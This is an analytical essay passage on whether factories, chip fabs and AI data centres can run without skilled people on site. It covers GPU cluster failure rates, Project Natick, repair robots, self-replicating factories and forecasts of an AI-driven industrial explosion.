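Fabs have gone further than Fanuc in automating material handling, and Fanuc's experience supports the chipmakers' plans in this area. Fanuc needed cameras, force sensors and motorised hands before its robots could clamp a loose casting. A much simpler robot can load a wafer, which always has the same size and shape and arrives in a standard carrier. Fabs also make enough chips to pay for special equipment, and they have many tools working in parallel, so they lose less production when one stops.

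Lights-out plants are a less encouraging precedent for the chipmaking process itself. A machining cell can cut the same part for years, and when a drill reaches its set life, the machine only has to swap in a duplicate from the magazine. An etch process drifts as residue builds up, changes again after each clean, and is replaced when the next generation of chips arrives. Each change needs the judgement of people who understand the tool. Fanuc took 22 years to refine an automated line for steel cabinets, which are a much more stable product than chips.

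Another difference is who understands the equipment. Fanuc designs its own robots, whereas Samsung and SK hynix understand their own processes but buy their tools from companies such as ASML and Lam, which know how the machines work inside. A fab without skilled staff on site would therefore depend on many outside specialists at once, and on someone to decide whether a defect began in the tool or in the recipe.

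The fab most likely to run at night with nobody on the production floor by 2030 is a memory fab that makes few products, has spare tools at each step and keeps maintenance crews elsewhere in the building. The crews would still have to come in when a chamber needed cleaning, unless a robot could open, clean and requalify it.

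## What lights-out plants predict about data centres

A data centre has less reason than a fab to keep people on its floor, because nobody has to load material or carry away products. Only electricity, data and heat move in or out, and a server stays in the same rack for years. People enter a server hall mainly to fix faults and to install or upgrade equipment. They also look after the building's machinery, such as pumps, generators and backup batteries. A hall can therefore stay dark for most of the day without using robots.

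### Staff at large AI sites

In early 2025 about 1,500 people were building the first data centre for Stargate, OpenAI's computing venture, in Abilene, Texas. Dotan (2025), in *The AI data-center boom is a job-creation bust*, reports that about 100 full-time employees would run its one million square feet. A cheese-packaging plant in the same city planned to employ 500 people on less than a third of that area, which is about 17 times as many people per square foot.

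Some accounts give only 57 jobs for Abilene. Quartz (2026) explains that 57 is the minimum the developer Lancium agreed to in return for a limit on its property tax. Crusoe, another of the developers, expects more than 100. According to Advisor Perspectives (2025), these include data-centre technicians, maintenance workers and operators for the site's power turbines.

Developers planned about 200 megawatts for Abilene's first phase, so 100 employees would mean one employee for every two megawatts. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana has a similar ratio. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* puts the number of permanent jobs there at 1,000, and Meta has planned an initial two gigawatts.

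Other forecasts are higher. Oracle (2026), which runs cloud services from Abilene, claims that a site typically employs more than a thousand people as its operations grow. Information Age reports that the backers of a planned site in Queensland promise 1,400 operational jobs, while a benchmark from the analysts DCGeeks implies about 700. Developers have a reason to choose the larger number because they want local support, and they may also count contractors.

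Even 100 employees is a small crew for a building that never closes. If they all worked rotating shifts, about 23 would be on site at any hour, including those who look after power and cooling.

### How often an AI cluster stops

AI companies train large models on thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing. In the usual method, called synchronous training, every GPU has to finish its share of a step before any can start the next. The cluster therefore behaves like a series line, and one failed part can stop all of it.

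Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3, on up to 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *From Detection to Recovery*. Hardware caused 78% of them, most often through GPU faults and GPU memory failures, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because software restarted the job from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress.

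Meta's more recent figures come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The table's rates per 1,000 servers assume eight GPUs per server; Salpekar and colleagues report the middle rate directly.

| Meta's training cluster | Average time between interruptions | Interruptions per 1,000 servers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 3.8 |
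| About 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 2.3 |
| About 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 6.4 |

Reliability per server improved between the first two clusters, but the larger one still stopped more often. At 100,000 GPUs, the rate of stoppages is almost three times what would be expected from the 32,000-GPU cluster. The extra network equipment that joins several buildings might explain some of the difference. Salpekar and colleagues call the 18-minute figure for the 100,000-GPU cluster an estimate in one place and production data in another, so it is less certain than the 32,000-GPU figure.

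Even with very reliable parts, failures are frequent at this scale. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of network links that each last five years on average. Five years is 43,800 hours, so a cluster with 100,000 of these links would lose its first in less than half an hour. Some components also slow down without failing, and a synchronous job then runs at the pace of the slowest one.

If a cluster stops every 18 minutes and takes ten minutes to restart, it trains for only 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues therefore divided the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group drops out and restarts while the others carry on, as in a factory that has replaced a series line with parallel cells. This cut Meta's stall to three minutes and raised useful training time to 80%.

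Software can also deal with many faults without anyone touching the equipment. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that in one month of 2018, Facebook's repair software fixed 99.7% of failures in the switches that connect each rack, but only 75% in the core network devices. Many of the core devices ran other companies' software, which was incompatible with the repair software. The remaining failures went to technicians.

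Meta's software replaces a broken server with a standby so that the job can restart, but someone still has to repair or replace the broken one later. If 78% of interruptions each took a technician two hours, the work on a 100,000-GPU cluster would occupy between eight and 23 full-time employees, depending on which failure rate is right. The true number could be lower, because many servers need only a reboot. On this estimate, Abilene's 100 employees would spend most of their time on other work.

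The hardest diagnoses need skilled engineers, but the engineers don't have to be on site. In the 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from errors in the calculations, for example because a processor sometimes returned a wrong result without reporting a fault. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and some of the searches took several days. They could do this from anywhere, because the evidence was in the data. A remote specialist has much less evidence for diagnosing a worn gearbox or a dirty etch chamber.

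### Leaving broken servers where they are

An operator could send nobody and let broken servers accumulate, which is called fail in place. If a share f of the remaining servers fails for good each year, the share still working after n years is (1 − f)ⁿ. The last column of the table shows how many servers the operator must install at the start to have 100 working after five years.

| Permanent failures | Working after five years | Average over the five years | Servers to install |
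|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 77% | 88% | 129 |
| 9% a year | 62% | 80% | 160 |
| 2% a month | 30% | 58% | 336 |
| 5% a month | 5% | 31% | 2,171 |

IBM reported these monthly rates for hardware failures in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Many but not all of the failures needed a vendor repair, so the bottom two rows are a worst case. Operators can also remove unreliable machines early. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1% after engineers addressed recurring faults and excluded unhealthy machines before training.

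Leaving failed servers unrepaired, or "fail in place", looks expensive for AI equipment. DCGeeks estimates that a large, efficient AI data centre creates one lasting job for every $33 million invested. Suppose two-thirds of that money buys servers and 5% of them fail each year. Over five years, an average of 12% of the servers, worth $2.6 million, would be out of use. A worker who costs $150,000 a year would cost $750,000 over the same period. Repairs also need parts, but the operator can spend a good deal on them before abandoning servers becomes cheaper.

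The calculation changes if servers fail much less often when nobody goes near them. Microsoft tested this at sea.

### Project Natick

Microsoft began Project Natick in 2013 to test whether a data centre could work on the seabed with nobody inside. Route Fifty's *The surprising benefits of underwater data centers* (2020) describes two trials. In August 2015 Microsoft placed a module the size of a shipping container about a kilometre off the US Pacific coast. In June 2018 it lowered a larger one, holding 864 standard servers in 12 racks, to 117 feet off Scotland's Orkney Islands.

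Microsoft sealed the servers in an underwater module and cooled them with sea water. It filled the module with nitrogen, which corrodes computer equipment less than oxygen does, as ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* explains. The servers ran for two years without a repair visit while researchers monitored them from land. A crew raised the module on 9 July 2020.

Microsoft reports that its undersea servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. Press counts of the failures differ. TechRadar gave eight among 855 undersea servers and ITPro eight among 864, while later reports gave six among 855 at sea and eight among 135 on land. The later counts, which give failure rates of 0.7% and 5.9%, fit Microsoft's ratio. But with only 14 failures in total, random variation means the true rate on land could be anywhere from about three to 24 times the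 rate at sea.

Ben Cutler, who led the project, thought the absence of people helped because nobody could knock a cable or disturb a neighbouring server. The nitrogen and the steady cooling could also explain the result, and Natick changed all three at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. New Atlas' *Microsoft retrieves its experimental underwater data center* reports that the team took air samples before opening the module and sent the failed servers and cables to headquarters for analysis.

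At Natick's failure rate, about 98% of servers would still work after five years. In the earlier cost example, the equipment out of use would be worth roughly $200,000 on average, well below the worker's $750,000 cost. In Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft*, Cutler similarly said that his economic model allowed for some rate of losses and that Natick was "considerably better than that." A filled and sealed room on land might capture some of the benefit without a ship. But Natick used ordinary servers from 2018, and the result may not apply to dense racks of GPUs.

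Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who heads its cloud operations, said that Natick had worked but that she was "not building subsea data centers anywhere in the world," according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*. The company planned to apply elsewhere what it had learned about vibration and its effects on servers.

### Under the sea and in orbit

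Other companies have continued to put data centres under water. The Chinese company Highlander lowered the first module of a commercial site off Hainan in 2023, and a related company has built another off Shanghai. If a crew has to raise a module to reach one broken server, all the others in it stop too, so the operator has a strong reason to wait until many have failed or the whole module is due for replacement.

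Repairs are harder still for data centres in orbit. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for solar-powered satellites that would carry its AI chips and exchange data by laser. Google aims to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Technicians cannot make repair visits to these satellites, so each one needs either enough spare capacity to last its working life or a robot that can reach it.

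*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates what the robotic version would need. Its reference design weighs about 61 tonnes per megawatt and consists partly of units that a robot can replace, though it also includes technical personnel. The model predicts that random failures and wear would require about 70 replacements per megawatt each year, or about 190 a day for a one-gigawatt station. The station would also need about 6.6 tonnes of supplies per megawatt each year, or 11% of its own weight. These are planning estimates with no flight record behind them, but they suggest that a large station would need its own repair industry, with depots, tugs and warehouses.

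### Robots that swap parts

A robot's job is much easier on land, where it can roll up to a rack and a person can rescue it if it gets stuck. In *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (2024), Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues propose that the software running a data centre should direct robots to service its hardware, sometimes before a part fails. They expect quicker repairs and fewer repairs that accidentally cause another fault. DatacenterDynamics reports that the Microsoft team rejected humanoids for most of this work in favour of modular robots built for specific tasks, and said it was "at the very start of this journey."

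Robots already patrol some data centres. In *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*, Jacobs reports that four-legged robots at Novva's site in Utah look for overheating equipment and alert technicians. DatacenterDynamics reports that Google has tested robots for handling hard drives. Cables and connectors are harder for robots to handle, and there are few published results on them.

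| Task | Setting | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap network cables, with two-armed robots | Meta's site in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025 | Slower than technicians and under supervision; no success rate |
| Reseat components, with wheeled robots | Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio | No success rate |
| Remove and replace every connector on a GPU switch | Microsoft demonstration | "High success rate", with no number |
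| Unplug, clean and reinsert one fibre cable | Analog Devices test board | 76% of 48 trials |
| Insert connectors of various types | Robot experiment in *Contact Harness* | 136 of 150 trials, or 91% |

WIRED made the Meta trials public in a report based on interviews with current and former workers. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports one worker's estimate that a successful cable robot could take over up to 80% of the work in some roles. Techstrong IT notes that this was not Meta's own projection. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that the industry had "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution." *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (Bai, 2026) reports that robots in earlier industry trials sometimes crushed servers while attempting simple jobs.

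The Analog Devices test shows why cables are hard for robots to handle. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test board with the same close-packed ports as a network rack. A person guided the robot through about 100 demonstrations of each phase of the job. In its best configuration, with two cameras, the robot grasped and reinserted the cable in 76% of trials, compared with 36% for a version with one camera. But the team had removed all the neighbouring cables, because the robot's two-fingered gripper was too clumsy to work between them.

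Microsoft's *CRAFT* describes a way to deal with that clutter. One arm slides a tool like a pair of chopsticks between the cables to part them, and a second arm plugs a transceiver, which converts electrical signals to light for a fibre cable, into the gap. The team has completed the whole sequence on real equipment but gives no failure rate.

*Contact Harness* (2026) has the highest measured success rate of these tests, at 91%. Most of its failures involved small plugs that slipped in the robot's fingers or that its camera could not see clearly. That rate is still low for a job with many connectors. If a switch had 32 cables and the robot had one attempt at each, it would reconnect all of them about 4% of the time. To finish 99% of such switches, the robot would need to succeed with each cable 99.97% of the time. Retries would help if failed attempts damaged nothing.

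### Where the factory precedent holds

Factories have long experience with swapping standard units, such as worn drills and robot hands. Replacing a drive or a server tray that slides out along rails is a similar task, and an operator with 10,000 identical trays can justify the effort of perfecting it. In a data centre, unlike a factory, software can move the computing work to other machines, so the robot can then take an hour over the repair or leave it until tomorrow.

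Liquid cooling fits that precedent less well. The densest AI racks pipe coolant to plates on the chips. A sensor or a patrolling robot can find a puddle, and software can shut a valve, but someone then has to find the leaking joint, drain the line, replace the seal, dry whatever got wet and check that the repair holds. The job is more like cleaning a chamber in a fab than changing a drill, and each leak may be in a different place.

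Power faults require work that is rare but urgent. A voltage dip at a Microsoft site in Australia in 2023 tripped the cooling units, and too few people were on site to restart them as the temperature rose. DatacenterDynamics reports that the system shut down servers to protect them, causing an outage, and that software could instead have restarted the cooling. Better software would handle another dip like that, but qualified electricians would still have to replace a burnt-out switchboard or a failed generator, either of which can take a whole hall out of service. Backup batteries and generators also need replacing before they fail, a job that *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023) lists under preventive maintenance.

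AI hardware also changes every year or two. As with a new product in a factory, each generation can bring different trays, connectors, cable routes and cooling, so the robots' tools and training have to change too. Meta has concluded internally that robots cannot handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, according to TechRepublic. A robot may need retraining for new hardware before engineers have worked out why it fails on the current hardware. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) predicts that operators will build more standardised halls that suit robots. That would help most if chipmakers kept the same connectors and tray sizes from one generation to the next.

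## Could a plant design, build and repair itself

A robot that swaps server trays needs someone to build it, repair it and redesign its hand when the trays change. To do without skilled people altogether, a plant would need machines for that work too. Closure is the share of a production system's needs, including parts, repair and design, that the system meets itself.

Fanuc has unusually high closure. Its robots help make robots, and its factories also make the motors, amplifiers and computer controls that go into them. But the company buys chips and some bearings, its engineers design each new model, and people repair the machines. Its closure therefore depends on whether the engineers count as part of the system. If only the machines count, the designs come from outside.

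Closure also depends on the unit of measurement. A plant that made 199 kg of each 200 kg robot and bought the last kilogram as chips and bearings would have 99.5% closure by weight, but it could not finish a robot without its suppliers.

### Von Neumann's machine and NASA's lunar factory

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to study what a machine would need to copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his design, in which the machine carries a tape of instructions and uses it twice. It follows the instructions to build a second machine, then copies the tape into that machine and switches it on. Copying the tape answers a common objection, that the machine would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

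Von Neumann imagined a self-reproducing machine in a "sea" of spare parts, picking them up one by one until it found the one it needed. He proved mathematically that a related model, made of cells on a grid, could reproduce. But a real factory has no such supply, and how much a machine must do to reproduce depends greatly on the quality of the parts it is given. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse to complete another robot, which counts as reproduction under a loose enough definition.

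A NASA summer study in 1980 designed a factory for the Moon. A "seed" of 100 tons would mine the soil, extract materials, make parts and assemble them, and would produce its own weight in new machinery each year. The team asked whether such a factory could make every kind of part it contained, make enough of them, and make them fast enough.

If the factory cannot make a part, its designers have to add a machine that can, but the new machine may contain parts that the factory cannot make either. Suppose each kind of part requires m new kinds on average. A design that starts with N kinds then ends up with:

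N + Nm + Nm² + … = N / (1 − m)

This works only if m is below 1. A design with 1,000 kinds of part would grow to 10,000 if m were 0.9 and to 100,000 if m were 0.99. If m were 1 or more, the list of parts would never end. The NASA team did not know the smallest size at which a group of machines could supply all its own needs.

The team did calculate closure for raw materials, using the amount of each element in lunar soil. By the team's figures, iron makes up 13.2% of the soil and copper only 14.4 parts per million. If the factory could extract 93% of the iron, a machine that was half iron would need about 4 kg of soil per kilogram of machine. If the same machine were 1% copper, the copper alone would require about 750 kg of soil per kilogram of machine.

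| Materials the factory would use | Soil per kg of machinery for complete closure |
|---|---|
| 18 elements, for a design suited to the Moon | 45 kg |
| 28 elements, from typical American consumption | 1,631 kg |
| 84 elements, from American industry as a whole | 2,984 kg |

All three reached at least 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kg of soil. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to import the last 5% to 10%, which they called "vitamin" parts. Freitas and Merkle give microchips and ball bearings as examples. The equipment to make a few ounces of chips weighs several tons, about 35,000 times as much as the chips.

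None of these percentages includes repair or design. The lunar factory was only a proposal. Its design included mobile robots for repairs, but Freitas and Gilbreath accepted that it might be inefficient without a few people on site to handle unforeseen problems. George Friedman, an engineering professor quoted in Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech Part 3*, recalled that people had often assured him self-replication was easy because von Neumann had already worked out the logic.

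### What the last share of labour is worth

A system can also have high closure in parts but still depend on human labour. Suppose a product takes H hours of labour and machines take over a share a of them. People still work (1 − a) × H hours on each product, so output per human hour can rise at most:

1 / (1 − a) times

| Share of labour done by machines | Human hours left from every 1,000 | Largest rise in output per human hour |
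|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2 times |
| 81% | 190 | 5 times |
| 95% | 50 | 20 times |
| 99% | 10 | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 times |

The last few percentage points therefore raise the limit far more than the first few. Going from 50% to 81% raises it from 2 to 5, while going from 99% to 99.9% raises it from 100 to 1,000.

A published automation rate, such as the 81% at Xiaomi's phone plant, counts steps rather than hours, so it does not measure this share. Suppose a phone has 100 steps, and the 81 automated ones used to take a worker five seconds each, while the 19 manual ones take 30 seconds each. Machines would have taken over only 42% of the labour, and output per human hour would be 1.7 times its earlier level, not the roughly five times that the 81% rate suggests. The rate also leaves out the people who make the parts and design the phone.

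Automation also creates work. If machines take over 990 of 1,000 hours of human work but need 40 hours of programming and repair by people, people still work 50 hours. The limit on output per hour of human work then falls from 100 times the original level to 20 times.

### The case for an industrial explosion

If machines could do all the labour, factories could build more factories without waiting for more workers. Some researchers expect AI to start this process, which they call an industrial explosion. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought.

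Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide that transformation into three phases. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, much as Trumpf's app already guides a customer's employee through a repair. In the second, robots take over the physical work and build more robots. In the third, machines make things with atomic precision, which no factory can do today. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

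The most detailed growth estimates come from Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, already exists. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

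Binder then uses American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In his model, he replaces the workers with robots and computers and calculates how quickly the system could make more of itself. For example, if machines and buildings worth $100 million can produce another $100 million worth in a year, after covering their own inputs and wear, the stock doubles in a year. Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also worked out how to find the fastest possible growth rate of such an economy.

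Today's economy grows more slowly because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Building factories faster would help little without people to work in them. Binder expects an automated economy to reinvest much more.

His estimates vary with the assumptions. Some come from a more technical series that begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. The fastest comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, which allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and production methods from any period since 1947.

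| Assumption | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Full automation, 2017 methods, all output reinvested | About one year |
| Only half the output reinvested | 20 months |
| Fossil fuels replaced at today's costs | Closer to two years than one |
| Robots and computing ten times as expensive, equipment used as much as now | Just over two years |
| Electricity generation, starting from today's economy | About four years, then two |
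| Methods chosen for speed | Four to eight months |

Small differences in these assumptions compound. Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated that after 18 years the lunar seed could produce 4 billion tons a year if all its machines helped to build each new one. If every factory copied only itself, once a year, output would reach about 13 million tons.

Binder's calculation shows that robot prices and ordinary construction times need not prevent rapid growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, he finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. But a commenter who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objected that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but barely address how likely it is. They assume machines can do all the work, which the factory record puts in doubt.

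### Repair in the growth model

Part 1 assumes that robots can change tools and do maintenance faster than human crews. Factories support the assumption about tool changes, since machine tools have changed their own drills for decades, but people still do nearly all repairs. If a robot economy needed human technicians, its growth would depend on how quickly it could train them.

Binder addresses such gaps with the labour-share limit. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the last one. At one doubling a year, this growth would take a little over four years, and he expects machines to take over the remaining tasks by then.

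This works only if the last task takes no more than its share of the hours and the freed workers can learn it. Both conditions are hard to meet for repair. An assembly worker may need years to become a good technician, and training centres such as those in Foshan are small. AI guidance could shorten the training by diagnosing faults, so that the worker only has to carry out the physical repair.

By Xiaomi's figures, its nut-loading humanoid still fails about once an hour. If a person needs five minutes to fix each failure, one person can look after about 12 robots. Output per human hour could then rise about 12-fold if the robots worked as fast as people and never broke down. Even then, the robots would stop without someone to fix their failures.

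A fast-growing economy might avoid some repairs by replacing broken robots. Robot makers told Sanneman and colleagues that they typically design for at least 16,000 hours of operation, while some robots last 80,000. A robot running nonstop would reach 16,000 hours in 1.8 years. If robot production doubled every year, the robots wearing out at any moment would have been built when production was 3.5 times smaller, so replacing them would take 28% of new production. For robots that lasted 80,000 hours, it would take 0.2%.

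Replacing broken robots is affordable if they are cheap, but less so for a press or a chip-making tool that costs millions. Someone or something also has to remove the broken robot and install the new one.

### Slow tests, rare faults and long supply chains

AI may be able to design a new robot in a day, but finding out how long it lasts still requires testing. To be 95% confident that the robot averages at least 100,000 hours between random failures, engineers need about 300,000 combined hours of operation without such a failure. A thousand robots running at the same time could accumulate those hours in under two weeks.

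Wear depends on how long each robot has run. If a gearbox starts to fail after 20,000 hours, the problem won't appear until the first robots have worked nonstop for 2.3 years, however many robots there are. In an economy that doubled every year, almost four in five robots would by then be newer copies with the same flaw. Engineers can save time by testing under heavier loads, but they must show that those loads cause the same kind of failure as normal use.

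One robot maker told Sanneman and colleagues that a robot arm has an innovation cycle of about seven years. AI could shorten the design work, and simulation could replace some of the tests. Binder avoids the long cycle in his main estimate by assuming no new technology beyond AGI and the robots it controls. But general-purpose repair robots would be new products, and their makers would need to test them.

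Rare faults are a bigger obstacle at the start than later, when a large fleet provides more examples of each fault. Equipment makers' remote service centres already pool such examples. If a fault affects one robot in 1,000 each year, a fleet of a million identical robots would provide 1,000 examples a year, enough to train a repair system. This advantage shrinks each time the makers change the design, so a robot economy would have to choose between improving its machines often and understanding them well.

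Long supply chains are harder to assess. In comments on Part 1, readers argued that chip production could become the main bottleneck because it is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of total capital, and that producers could make up for long lead times by starting more production at once. He acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden within a larger sector in his data.

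A product's small share of capital is weak evidence that it will not be a bottleneck, just as a small share of weight is weak evidence of closure. A robot cannot work without its chips, however cheap they are. Another reader suggested that older chips would be much easier to mass-produce than the most advanced ones. That would help with motor controls, but less with AI systems that need the newest processors. Chip factories still rely on people to clean and requalify their tools.

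### Forty years of similar forecasts

Between 1973 and 1976 Japan's trade ministry supported a study of unmanned manufacturing. According to Freitas and Zachary, the study proposed a plant that would make about 2,000 different parts with a crew of ten, where a conventional factory needed about 750 workers. Its goals included "self-diagnosis and self-reproduction". The study led to a seven-year research programme costing 12 billion yen, about $57 million.

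Using a crew of ten in place of 750 would leave machines doing 98.7% of the labour and raise output per worker 75-fold. Fanuc's founder claimed a fivefold rise for his 1980 plant, which was one of the best results of its time but only a fifteenth of the study's target.

Freitas and Zachary also cited Fanuc's planned robot factory as evidence that a self-replicating plant was feasible. They expected that using robots to make robots would lower prices, which would increase demand and lead to still more automation, ending in "superautomation". The first steps of their argument resemble today's argument for an industrial explosion. Robots have since spread to many more factories, but Fanuc still keeps engineers on site, and General Motors and Tesla had to scale back ambitious automation plans.

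Forecasts for the next few years are more modest than Binder's. Nieves mentions analysts who expect at least one fully automated car assembly plant in China or the United States by 2030. Chipmakers have also set 2030 as their target for autonomous fabs.

Past failures are good evidence that companies underestimate how hard it is to automate the last few jobs, but weaker evidence that it can't be done. Fanuc's founder objected to the cost of replacing the last few workers, but in an economy short of workers, replacing one more would be worth much more than the wage saved.

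### Whether AI breaks the precedent

The machines in those earlier plants mostly repeated programmed movements. Binder argues that industrial arms have been strong and precise enough for more than 50 years but could not see or think. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that machines can do skilled physical work under competent control. If AI could provide that control, the record of fixed automation would be a poor guide to whether factories can run without skilled people on site.

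AI is the best reason to expect automation to do more in future than it has in the past. Repair requires working out what is wrong and adapting to what the technician finds, and earlier automation could do neither. AI systems now help with diagnosis in factories, though most reports of gains come from the companies that use or sell these systems.

In 1982 Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that recent advances had made it "far easier" to automate the whole design process. They expected that a person would eventually describe what a product had to do and a computer would work out the rest. Engineers now have powerful design software, but people still decide how to lay out a factory and which machines it needs.

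AI has made faster progress in writing software. Binder says researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic claimed that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how much engineering work the model saved people.

Some of this ability should carry over to factories, because robot programs, machine settings and production schedules are also software. An AI system could write a robot program and test it thousands of times in simulation before a changeover. Simulation is less reliable for a new gripper, because its grip may depend on friction or a slightly bent part. A new production line needs the longest test, because some faults appear only after months of operation. So AI is likely to take over design sooner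 where a computer can check the result.

Robots' physical skills are also improving, but from a lower level. Binder points to robots that can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The recent tests with fibre cables and connectors came closer to repair, but the robots did not have to find an unknown fault, take a machine apart and make it work again. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, stresses reliability, long-term deployment and the transfer of skills from simulation to the real world. It describes the field's task as moving on from "narrow automation".

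Binder himself says that current AI systems are not close to AGI and that he has failed to automate his own job. The wider economy does not yet show the change he describes. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth and reported no decisive evidence of it as of July 2026. These indicators would probably lag, since a new kind of repair robot could work well in one factory long before it affected national output.

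AI could reduce the skill needed on site before it removes the need for people there. A worker with little training could wear a camera and follow an AI system's instructions to open a machine, measure a voltage and replace a part. The plant would still need someone who could tell when the instructions were wrong, particularly around high voltages and heavy robot arms.
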